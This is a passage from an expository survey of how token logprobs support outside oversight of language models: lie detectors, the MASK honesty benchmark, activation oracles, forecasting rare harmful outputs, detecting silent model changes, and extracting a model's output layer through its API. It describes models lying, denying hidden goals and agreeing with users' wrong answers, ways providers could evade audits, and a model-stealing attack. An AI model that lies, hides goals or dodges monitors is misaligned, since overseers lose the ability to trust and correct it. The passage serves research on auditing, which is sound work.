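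Without retraining, the detector transferred surprisingly well to new topics, with an average AUROC above 0.99, and to four versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to lie, where it scored between 0.94 and 1.00. Scores varied more across five fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B, from 0.46 to 1.00. In 52 role-play scenarios where a lie would serve the model's goal but nobody had told it to lie, the detector scored 0.76. It failed on sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's wrong answer, scoring 0.42.

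A second version of the detector replaces each yes or no with the difference between the logprobs of the two words. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after an honest answer and 0.7 after a lie. Its most likely reply is "yes" both times, so the first version gets the same input. But the logprob difference falls from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The table shows each version's AUROC with the questions about lying and with the ambiguous ones.

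| Test | About lying: logprobs | About lying: yes or no | Ambiguous: logprobs | Ambiguous: yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about one topic only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Lies told to reach a goal | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Errors induced by biased examples | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Other models told to lie | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
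| Models fine-tuned to lie | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Across all ten experiments and three kinds of question, logprobs did better in 19 of 30 comparisons, worse in three, and tied in eight, with all the ties at 0.98 or above. So logprobs helped most with the harder and more realistic lies.

An overseer without logprobs could estimate the probabilities by asking each question many times, which Pacchiardi and colleagues suggested but did not try. Telling a probability of 0.9 from one of 0.7 takes about 30 samples, so 48 questions would need roughly 1,400 replies for each suspected lie. Fewer might be enough, since the classifier pools the answers to all the questions.

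### What later tests found

The 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) retrained the logprob version on each of 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. It worked on models prompted to lie, and better on more capable ones. The researchers then tested "model organisms", which they had trained to have a known flaw. One kind, for example, believes that its user is female, acts on that belief and denies having it.

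On these models, the detector's median AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.62. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance. Training was only part of the problem, because the detector was still near chance when Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to make an ordinary model keep the same secret about gender. The detector may have learned to recognise false answers to factual questions more than lying in general.

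A direct question seems to work better. Hollinsworth and colleagues ask the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtract the logprob of "Yes" from that of "No". They tested how well this "self-report logit" separated false denials of a hidden goal from true ones in eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for their activation probe. This is striking because the logit needs only two logprobs, which are available with grey-box access, while the probe needs the model's internals.

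The text of a model's answer may be much less useful than its logprobs for detecting lies. When Pacchiardi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 "Did you just lie?", it never admitted to a lie. If a model always denies lying, a detector that sees only the text of the denials can't tell which ones are false, but the logprobs can still differ between denials.

The self-report result has limits. All eight organisms derive from a single 27-billion-parameter model, and the researchers kept only lies that a monitor could recognise in the model's written reasoning. In a separate test, where a hint had led models to change their answers, the logit did worse than the probe on three models, including the two with the fewest active parameters. Neither study trained a model to defeat the detectors, which the developer of a deceptive model could attempt.

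### Belief from neutral questions

MASK tests honesty without using probabilities. Each of its 1,500 examples uses a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. A "pressure prompt", such as a request for a press statement that the truth would undermine, gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. Separately, the model answers three neutrally worded questions about the same fact, plus two indirect ones if the proposition is yes-or-no. A second language model identifies the answer each reply commits to, and a program compares those answers.

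An example counts as "no belief" if the neutral answers disagree, and as evasion if the model avoids committing itself under pressure. Neither counts as a lie. The 30 models tested, all now old, did poorly. Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, and no model in the main results was explicitly honest in more than 46%. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but -0.60 with honesty.

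The second correlation needs careful interpretation because the honesty score is one minus the share of lies. A model would score 100% if it refused every request or knew too little to hold consistent beliefs. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often. Larger models therefore have more opportunities to lie by this definition, which may explain part of the negative correlation.

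Asking a question repeatedly is also an imprecise way to measure belief. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.7 and another with 0.3, three independent samples will all agree only 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), so MASK would usually record no belief. A logprob would show that the model leans towards the first answer. MASK's caution is reasonable in a test of lying, since contradicting a weak leaning is hardly a lie.

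Two checks support the method. Human labels agreed with the automated verdict on 86.4% of 150 examples. In a follow-up meant to remove the pressure, the researchers also asked GPT-4o whether it had answered honestly, and its replies matched MASK's verdict in 83.6% of the clear cases. An outside overseer can run the whole test with black-box access, so withholding logprobs does little to hinder testing for plain factual lies under pressure.

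### How far to trust an activation oracle

An overseer with white-box access can use an activation oracle to investigate what information a model holds. The oracle is a second language model, trained to take in the first model's activations and answer questions about them in words. Its answers come with no measure of confidence, so *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways of adding one.

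The experiment used models trained to hint at a secret word but never write it. The oracle received only the models' activations and had to name the word, which was one of 20. Four oracles, with 8 billion to 27 billion parameters, each made 6,000 attempts per method. The table gives the range across the four. Lower calibration error is better.

| Source of confidence | AUROC | Calibration error |
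|---|---|---|
| Number written by the oracle | 0.40 to 0.53 | 0.56 to 0.78 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.07 to 0.43 |
| Probability of the answer word | 0.67 to 0.91 | 0.04 to 0.26 |
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0.72 to 0.89 | 0.06 to 0.18 |
| Scores for all 20 candidate words | 0.92 to 0.96 | 0.08 to 0.13 |

The written confidence number was useless, and one oracle wrote "100" nearly every time. The researchers got a useful signal by offering five confidence labels and reading the probability of each. The most likely label was almost always "very high", but the probabilities still varied, as they had with the lie detector.

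Scoring the candidates also made the answers better. Accuracy was 22% to 43% when the oracle wrote freely, and 53% to 65% when it had to choose from the list. Many of the free answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the right one. But an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no list of candidates. In that case agreement among 20 samples is the safest choice, and a single answer's probability ranks answers nearly as well for a twentieth of the generation cost. If the auditor also has a large set of labelled answers, rescaling can make that probability about as well calibrated too. (The researchers fitted the rescaling on half of their data.)

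The auditor runs the oracle that produces these probabilities, so a provider hiding logprobs from its customers doesn't hinder this method. But the auditor can't use the method if the provider withholds activations.

### Behaviour too rare to sample

Probabilities are hardest to replace when the behaviour is rare. If a behaviour has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent samples is 1 - (1 - p)^N. For that chance to reach 95%,

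N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p) ≈ 3/p

For a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000, N is about 300,000. At the GPT-6.1 Sol price used earlier, sampling that many answers costs about $900 if each takes 300 reasoning tokens and $60,000 if each takes 20,000. Even then, the overseer would probably see only a few cases. Estimating p to within a tenth of its value takes about 10 million samples, which would cost $30,000 to $2 million. If a company serves a billion answers a day, the same behaviour would occur about 10,000 times daily.

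The probability of one fixed output is far cheaper to find. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log is the sum of their logprobs. A ten-token sentence with an average logprob of -1.15 has a total of -11.5, or about 1 in 100,000, and a single pass through the model is enough to compute it. (Tests for whether a text was in the training data use the same kind of score.)

This shortcut needs an API that lets the tester supply an output and returns the logprob of every token in it. The usual list of the 20 most likely tokens is not enough, because a safety-trained model will often rank the first word of a harmful answer below the top 20. A single pass is also not enough for a reasoning model, because it covers only one possible chain of reasoning.

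### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used such probabilities to predict failures that had not yet happened. It gave each test query an "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries may produce no failures, but it still shows how likely the worst queries were to produce one.

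The method turns each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = -ln(-ln p), which rises with p. It takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line between each score and the log of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the riskiest query in a much larger set:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here n is the number of queries in deployment, and a and b come from the fit.

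Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries each have a failure probability p of at least 1 in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 1 in 10,000. From the first threshold to the second, -ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so a tenfold increase in queries divides -ln p by 1.5. If this pattern continues, two more tenfold increases bring it to 4.1. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is therefore a failure probability of about 1 in 60, although none of the 1,000 test queries was likely to cause a failure.

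In most experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a fixed sentence, or a keyword within it, that revealed information about a dangerous substance. They tested two Claude models and their base versions, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Forecasts that were too low, the more dangerous error, occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

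The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, could see model logprobs that ordinary customers can't. They also tried the method using text alone, drawing 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries. The forecasts were still good, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. But 100 samples can't distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from zero, so this version works only when some test queries already produce failures fairly often.

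The forecasts also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and the experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a rare kind of prompt that would probably be missing from a test of a million prompts but would turn up about 100 times in ten billion. Fitting a line to the test scores would not reveal it. Attackers can also use forecasts. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between two models for writing adversarial prompts, and when the two differed greatly, the choice was right 79% of the time.

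### Beyond one fixed wording

A fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for a behaviour that a model can express in thousands of ways. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, criticise Jones and colleagues on this point and replace the sentence with importance sampling. They alter a model's activations to make harmful answers common, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the alteration:

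(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of samples, p and q are the probabilities of answer xᵢ under the original and altered models, and h is 1 if a judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. If half the altered model's answers are harmful, and the p/q ratios of those harmful answers average 1/5,000, the original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 1 in 10,000.

With this method, 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of that size, while 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no example of the behaviour. Overall, it matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires the model's weights and the probability of each whole answer.

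Angell and colleagues also showed that single answers can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely token, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples. Rewording one request to Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 0.19 in the worst of 25 harmless-looking paraphrases. A precise probability for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when another user words the request differently.

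Estimating the probability of even rarer events is still a research problem. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) introduced methods for cases where sampling finds nothing. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested estimators on probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Other methods use internal activations to avoid this, but one of them tends to overestimate. All the models in the later study had four layers or fewer.

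Behaviours that come in degrees can also be measured from text alone. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this for excessively long answers. The method keeps the prompts that produced the longest answers, changes them slightly, and repeats the selection. It then multiplies the shares kept in each round, so five rounds that each keep one in ten reach a probability of 1 in 100,000. It needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without logprobs. Because the method builds its prompts from random numbers, its results can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often real users will meet the behaviour. It would also work poorly for a behaviour that gives no partial signs in the text.

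Developers can measure more common failures by counting them in test conversations. OpenAI does this by taking recent conversations, removing the old model's replies and having a new model write its own. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that, for GPT-5.4, this method correctly predicted whether a failure would become more or less common 92% of the time, among failures whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. It also reports that public chat data gave weaker but still informative predictions, so outside auditors could use the method too. Eshra and colleagues point out that the method loses precision as failures become rarer.

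### What a model will say and what it believes

The main objection to all these uses of token probabilities is that the probabilities measure what a model will output, not what it believes. This is a serious problem for tests of honesty, but it hardly matters for forecasts of rare behaviour, because there the overseer wants to know what the model will output or do.

Pacchiardi and colleagues built a lie detector whose score had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.96 with the chance that the model would lie in its next replies. The detector raised false alarms when a prompt had told the model to lie but the model had not yet done so, and it could miss a real lie if the model had been told to be truthful from then on. So it seems to measure a disposition to lie rather than whether the model has just lied. One of the paper's examples, which compares two similar instructions, doesn't fit this reading.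 The detector predicted more lying after the first instruction (76%) than after the second (17%), but the paper lists lying rates of 1% and 28% respectively.

A model may also say something false without holding a contrary belief. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green. It may have come to believe this, or it may have learned the sentence as a reflex, but it is not lying in either case. To check that their own model organisms held real beliefs, they tested whether those beliefs affected unrelated tasks. For example, they checked whether a model that secretly took its user to be female used feminine endings when translating into French. The two versions built on the newer base model acted on the trained belief in 78% of such tests. Cooney and colleagues admit that this approach is circular, because proving that a model holds a hidden belief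 is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can already expose.

A model's beliefs can even depend on the role it is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and to deny doing so. Their probe caught 94% of these denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. In that role, the model may not have "believed" it had the goal of promoting the company. If so, an audit that never triggered the business role could find nothing wrong.

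The objection is weaker when an overseer compares probabilities across situations. In the self-report test, logprobs separated true denials from false ones fairly well, even though both could use the same words. This is evidence that the logprobs reflect more than the wording, though they could reflect a readiness to confess rather than a belief. Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors may be useful as one audit tool among several, even if they respond only to something that tends to accompany lying. A safety argument would need more, such as 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a particular goal, and the researchers think current methods are far from supporting such a claim.

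## Detecting unannounced changes to a deployed model

An audit describes the model that a provider was serving on the day of the test, and it may no longer apply if the provider later changes the model. Chauvin and colleagues point out that regulators assess a model once and then assume that the API will keep serving it. The provider can alter the weights, the hardware or the hidden instructions in the system prompt without changing the model's name, so overseers can't rely on the name to detect a change.

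### The incidents of 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok had three such changes on the social network X in 2025, all of them to its instructions. In February it briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, which an xAI co-founder blamed on a rogue employee. On 14 May someone altered the prompt to dictate an answer on a political topic, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI called this change unauthorised, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). On 7 July an update brought back some old instructions, and Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports.

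xAI traced the July behaviour to a few lines of text, which Willison (2025) quotes. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI had promised after the May incident to publish Grok's system prompts, as VentureBeat reported, but a published prompt doesn't prove which prompt the bot is using.

Anthropic's problems that summer were accidents, and much harder to notice. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company's own account, describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of requests at the start and 16% in the worst hour. Routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server once was likely to reach it again. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the bugs. The first began on 5 August, and Anthropic's incident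 page, *Model output quality* (2025), reported fixes for all three only on 12 September.

Monitoring a model's API can miss changes to the products built on it. In spring 2026, three changes degraded the coding tool Claude Code and two related products but left the API unaffected, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. InfoQ (2026) adds that neither internal evaluations nor staff use of the product caught any of the three. An API monitor would have missed them too, just as a monitor of xAI's API would not check the prompt of the bot on X.

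Some users get the wrong model from the start. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer doesn't sell them. They found 187 academic papers that had used one. Of the 24 endpoints they tested, 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's API but about 37% through the resellers. Scores for harmful behaviour were nearly twice the official figure in some cases and below it in others, so a safety study run through a reseller could overstate or understate how harmful the official model's behaviour is.

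### Logprob tracking

In December 2025 Chauvin and colleagues published a cheap way to watch an API for changes, which they call logprob tracking. The auditor sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the top-k logprobs. The auditor does this N times in one period and N times in another. Because logprobs vary a little between identical requests, a simple check for equality would raise constant false alarms. The method instead averages each token's logprob within each period and compares the averages:

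S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ - āᵢ⁽²⁾|

Here n is the number of different tokens that appear in any of the replies' lists, and āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are the average logprobs of token i in the first and second periods.

Suppose that only two tokens appear, and that the auditor makes three requests in each period.

| Period | Logprobs of "The" | Logprobs of "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Before | -0.98, -1.00, -1.02 | -1.95, -2.00, -2.05 |
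| After | -1.08, -1.10, -1.12 | -1.75, -1.80, -1.85 |

The averages differ by 0.10 for "The" and 0.20 for "A", so S is 0.15. To check whether noise could explain this, the auditor runs a permutation test, which shuffles the six requests into two new groups of three and computes S again. If nothing had changed, the labels "before" and "after" would be arbitrary, and shuffled groups would often give an S of at least 0.15.

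There are 20 ways to make the split, and only the true one and its mirror image give 0.15 or more. The p-value is the share of splits that give a value at least as high as the true one does, so here it is 2/20, or 0.10. The evidence is weak only because the sample is so small. With ten requests in each period, as in the paper's experiments, there are 184,756 splits, and an equally clear shift would give a p-value of about 1 in 92,000.

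In this example the probability of "The" fell from 0.37 to 0.33 and that of "A" rose from 0.14 to 0.17. An auditor who could only count first words would need about a thousand replies from each period to notice the change.

### How small a change it can detect

Chauvin and colleagues also built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 slightly altered variants of a model by fine-tuning it on real chats, adding random noise to its weights, or pruning it (setting some weights to zero). They applied it to five open models of up to 8 billion parameters and compared logprob tracking with two methods that need only text. One asks 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and compares the accuracy on each. The other, Model Equality Testing, compares the wording of 50-token answers to 25 prompts. The costs are for a year of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices.

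| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The methods differ much more in cost than in accuracy. The 95% confidence intervals for logprob tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and the algebra questions (0.802 to 0.944) overlap considerably. But the averages cover both large and small changes, and logprob tracking is clearly better at detecting small ones. At a threshold of 0.9 AUROC, Model Equality Testing could detect pruning only when it removed half the weights, and the algebra questions could detect it only when it removed one in 16. Logprob tracking could detect the removal of one in 1,024, the smallest amount tested. It could also detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. A longer prompt improved the AUROC by only about 0.01.

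All three methods had trouble detecting fine-tuning that trains only small LoRA adapters. On the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step, and it took 256 LoRA steps to move them as far as that one ordinary step. The experiment used the same very low learning rate for both. Developers usually choose a much higher rate for LoRA, so their changes are probably easier to detect.

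### Four months of monitoring

The researchers then tracked 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year.

Of the 37 changes, 34 were in open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. The other three were on endpoints from OpenAI, xAI and Azure, which had fewer changes partly because they accounted for only about a quarter of the total monitoring time. Adjusted for monitoring time, the open-weight endpoints still changed about four times as often, at 1.1 times a year against 0.27. None of OpenAI's own 19 endpoints had a flagged change.

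Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real, because providers don't publish a record to compare them with. To limit false alarms, the researchers compared each 24 hours of data with the next 24, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the listed tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The shift in the example above would have been far too small to be flagged, so the field study probably missed many changes of the size that the method could detect in the laboratory. It could also have missed short-lived changes, because one that lasted 16 hours, like Grok's in July, would fill at most two-thirds of a 24-hour window.

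When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The hosting companies Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

An alarm also doesn't identify the cause of a change. In one case the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a harmless change to the way the provider turned tokens into text. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads only text and needs 800 short requests for each check. In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. An auditor who learns this may decide that the old safety tests still hold, but would want to rerun a few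 of them first.

### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Logprob tracking works only where an API returns logprobs, and most APIs don't. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026), from the same group, describes a method that needs only the text of the reply. The method is called B3IT, for "black-box border input tracking". A border input is a prompt for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied.

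To see why such prompts are useful, take a model with only two possible tokens, whose logits differ by g. At temperature T, the probability of the first token is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(-g/T))

If the two tokens are tied, g is 0 and p is 0.5. Suppose a small update to the model raises g to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p becomes 0.5025, and an auditor would need hundreds of thousands of replies to detect the difference. At a temperature of 0.001, p becomes 0.99995. Replies that used to split evenly between the two tokens are now nearly always the first one, and an auditor can detect this with a handful of requests. But if g had started at 2, the model would have given the first token every time at the low temperature, both before and after the update, and the auditor could not have detected the change from those replies.

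The paper proves a general version of this. For two tokens, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of each reply, which determines how easily the best possible test can detect a small change δ in the gap, is

p(1 - p)δ² / T²

As T approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit if there is a tie, because p(1 - p) stays at 1/4. Otherwise, the ratio falls to zero, because p(1 - p) shrinks much faster than T².

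Near-ties behave like ties because models round their numbers and the load on a server slightly alters its calculations, though exact ties should almost never occur in theory. To find near-ties, the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps any that produce more than one answer. The auditor then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. Each later check needs only three replies to each prompt, or 15 in all.

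### What auditors lose without probabilities

On an enlarged version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method reached 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT scored 0.87 when detecting a single step of fine-tuning. Its overall results were close to those of logprob tracking.

B3IT costs 16 times as much as logprob tracking mainly because it makes 15 requests an hour instead of one. At one request an hour, logprob tracking costs $0.14 a year, but it takes ten hours after a change to collect ten new samples. At ten requests an hour, it would cost about $1.40 a year, not much less than B3IT. Using probabilities made this kind of auditing cheap, and choosing better prompts then recovered most of the benefit without them.

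In live tests, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one border input on 73% of them after trying up to 1,000 prompts each. Trying 2,000 prompts raised this to 76%, and paying for reasoning on models that would not answer without it raised it to 78%. All the endpoints were cheap, with an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens, so the 78% may not hold for the most capable models. In an earlier search, they found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API but none for the same model on Amazon's cloud service, after about 15,000 requests.

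They also monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had begun redirecting requests for an old Mistral model to an entirely different one. Checking one of these endpoints every hour would cost an average of $0.52 a year.

Hidden reasoning is a more serious limit. B3IT relies on the first token the model generates, and its search failed on two endpoints because the provider hid the reasoning that came before the answer. OpenAI hides the reasoning of its strongest models, which also return no logprobs, so neither method can be used cheaply on them. A border input for one model is also hardly more likely than any other prompt to be one for a different model, so the auditor may need to find new ones after each change, as Leshin and colleagues note.

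### Replaced models and partial changes

Other methods can check whether a model has been replaced even when its reasoning is hidden. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask obscure factual questions that the official model answers the same way every time, including some that it always gets wrong. These repeated errors are hard to detect as hallucinations, but they help identify the model because another model is less likely to make them. The auditor counts the answers that differ from the official model's and tests whether there are more than the official model's own variation would explain.

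In tests on 16 endpoints, this method caught all 155 swaps to a model in the same or a lower price tier, with no false alarms in 16 control tests. It also flagged seven of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms. A check of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67. The method is designed to tolerate small differences, so it can't replace a test that detects a single step of fine-tuning.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) lower the price further by asking models to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, and 250 requests costing between $0.003 and $0.048 were usually enough to tell two models apart. But the test could also flag a change of model when only the settings were different.

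A change that affects only some requests is harder to catch. Suppose an auditor had run logprob tracking with the field study's settings on a service with Anthropic's routing bug. When the bug affected 0.8% of requests, 24 independent requests would have had only an 18% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. When it affected 16%, the logprobs of the affected replies would have had to differ from normal by more than 6 to push S above 1.0. Sticky routing makes detection even harder, because an auditor's account might never reach a wrong server.

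*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test designed for such mixtures. The auditor needs a local copy of the claimed model and uses its probabilities to calculate how surprising each returned answer is, so the provider has to return only text. Honest providers choose different temperatures and other settings, which tend to make all the answers more surprising or all less so. The method therefore adjusts for a common shift first, then counts the answers that are still very surprising.

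With 200 requests, the test detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. Two older tests, adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest settings, never detected a 10% substitution. The new test failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model running on its developer's own platform. It also requires the model's weights, so an auditor without them can't use it on a closed model.

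### Could a provider defeat these tests?

A provider that wanted to hide a change could try to recognise an auditor's requests and answer only those with the original model. Logprob tracking is easy to recognise because it sends the letter "x" every hour and asks for one token, which few real customers do. B3IT's short, odd prompts are only slightly harder to recognise. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could also use a substitute model for only part of its traffic, and use it less often when it suspects an audit.

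Auditors can respond by making their requests harder to recognise. Fang and colleagues generate new questions in private and word them like ordinary ones. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses natural queries and sends each only once, but it is one of the two tests that failed to detect a 10% substitution in the *API-TAIL* comparison. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no guarantee against a provider that can recognise every test question. Chauvin and colleagues argue that treating test requests differently could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would hurt a provider more than admitting to an update. That last claim seems plausible for a large company, but less so for an anonymous reseller.

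A provider can also obstruct monitoring without deceiving anyone. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. At GPT-4.1 prices, this would raise the yearly cost of logprob tracking from $0.14 to only about $1.70. Removing logprobs makes that method impossible, and fixing the temperature or hiding the reasoning would disable B3IT.

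None of the 2025 incidents at xAI or Anthropic appears to have involved an attempt to fool a monitor. A test that a determined cheat could evade is still worth a few dollars a year to catch accidents and careless updates. A provider can also track logprobs on its own servers, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest, without revealing them to customers. An outsider who doesn't trust the provider needs stronger evidence, such as cryptographic or hardware verification that ties each answer to a particular set of weights.

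## Recovering a model's output layer and hidden prompts

A model's output probabilities reveal information about the weights that produced them. Two research teams independently published this finding in March 2024. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, presented it as a way to steal one layer of a closed model through its API. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, instead argued that customers could use it to check what a provider is serving.

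### A short vector and a tall matrix

The last step of a typical language model turns a list of numbers, the hidden vector, into one logit for each token. The hidden vector is short compared with the vocabulary. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA it has 4,096 numbers, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The model multiplies the hidden vector h by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token:

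z = Wh

The length of h is the model's width, and W is its output layer.

A toy model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens. The table shows its output layer and its logits for three prompts, whose hidden vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1).

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
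| D | 3, 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| E | 2, -2 | 2 | -2 | 2 |

Each prompt gives five logits, which together define a point in five-dimensional space. The logits for prompt 3 are exactly those for prompt 2 plus twice those for prompt 1. The logits for any other third prompt would also be a combination of those two sets, because the hidden vector has only two numbers. Any three logit vectors from this model are therefore linearly dependent, and all its outputs lie in a single plane.

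Someone who sees only the logits can use this to find the width by counting the outputs that add a new direction. In the toy model, the count is 2. Real outputs contain rounding errors, so a new one is never an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculate singular values, which measure how far the outputs extend in each independent direction, and look for a sudden drop. This gave the width to within 1 for five of the six open models they tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and they found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

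The method works on logprobs too, because subtracting the average from each list removes the shared constant that separates them from the logits.

The same outputs partly reveal the output layer. If the developer doubled every number in the first column of W and halved the first number in every hidden vector, the logits would stay the same, so an outsider couldn't detect the change. In general, an outsider can recover W only up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix, which leaves four of the ten numbers in the toy model undetermined. The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion parameters and a width of 8,192. Its output layer contains about 262 million numbers, or 0.4% of the model, and 67 million of them would remain undetermined.

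The method does not recover the model's other layers. It depends on the last step being linear, but the other layers include non-linear steps, where doubling an input does not necessarily double the output. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer.

### What the attack recovered

OpenAI allowed the team to test the attack on five models that it was serving in January 2024.

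| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

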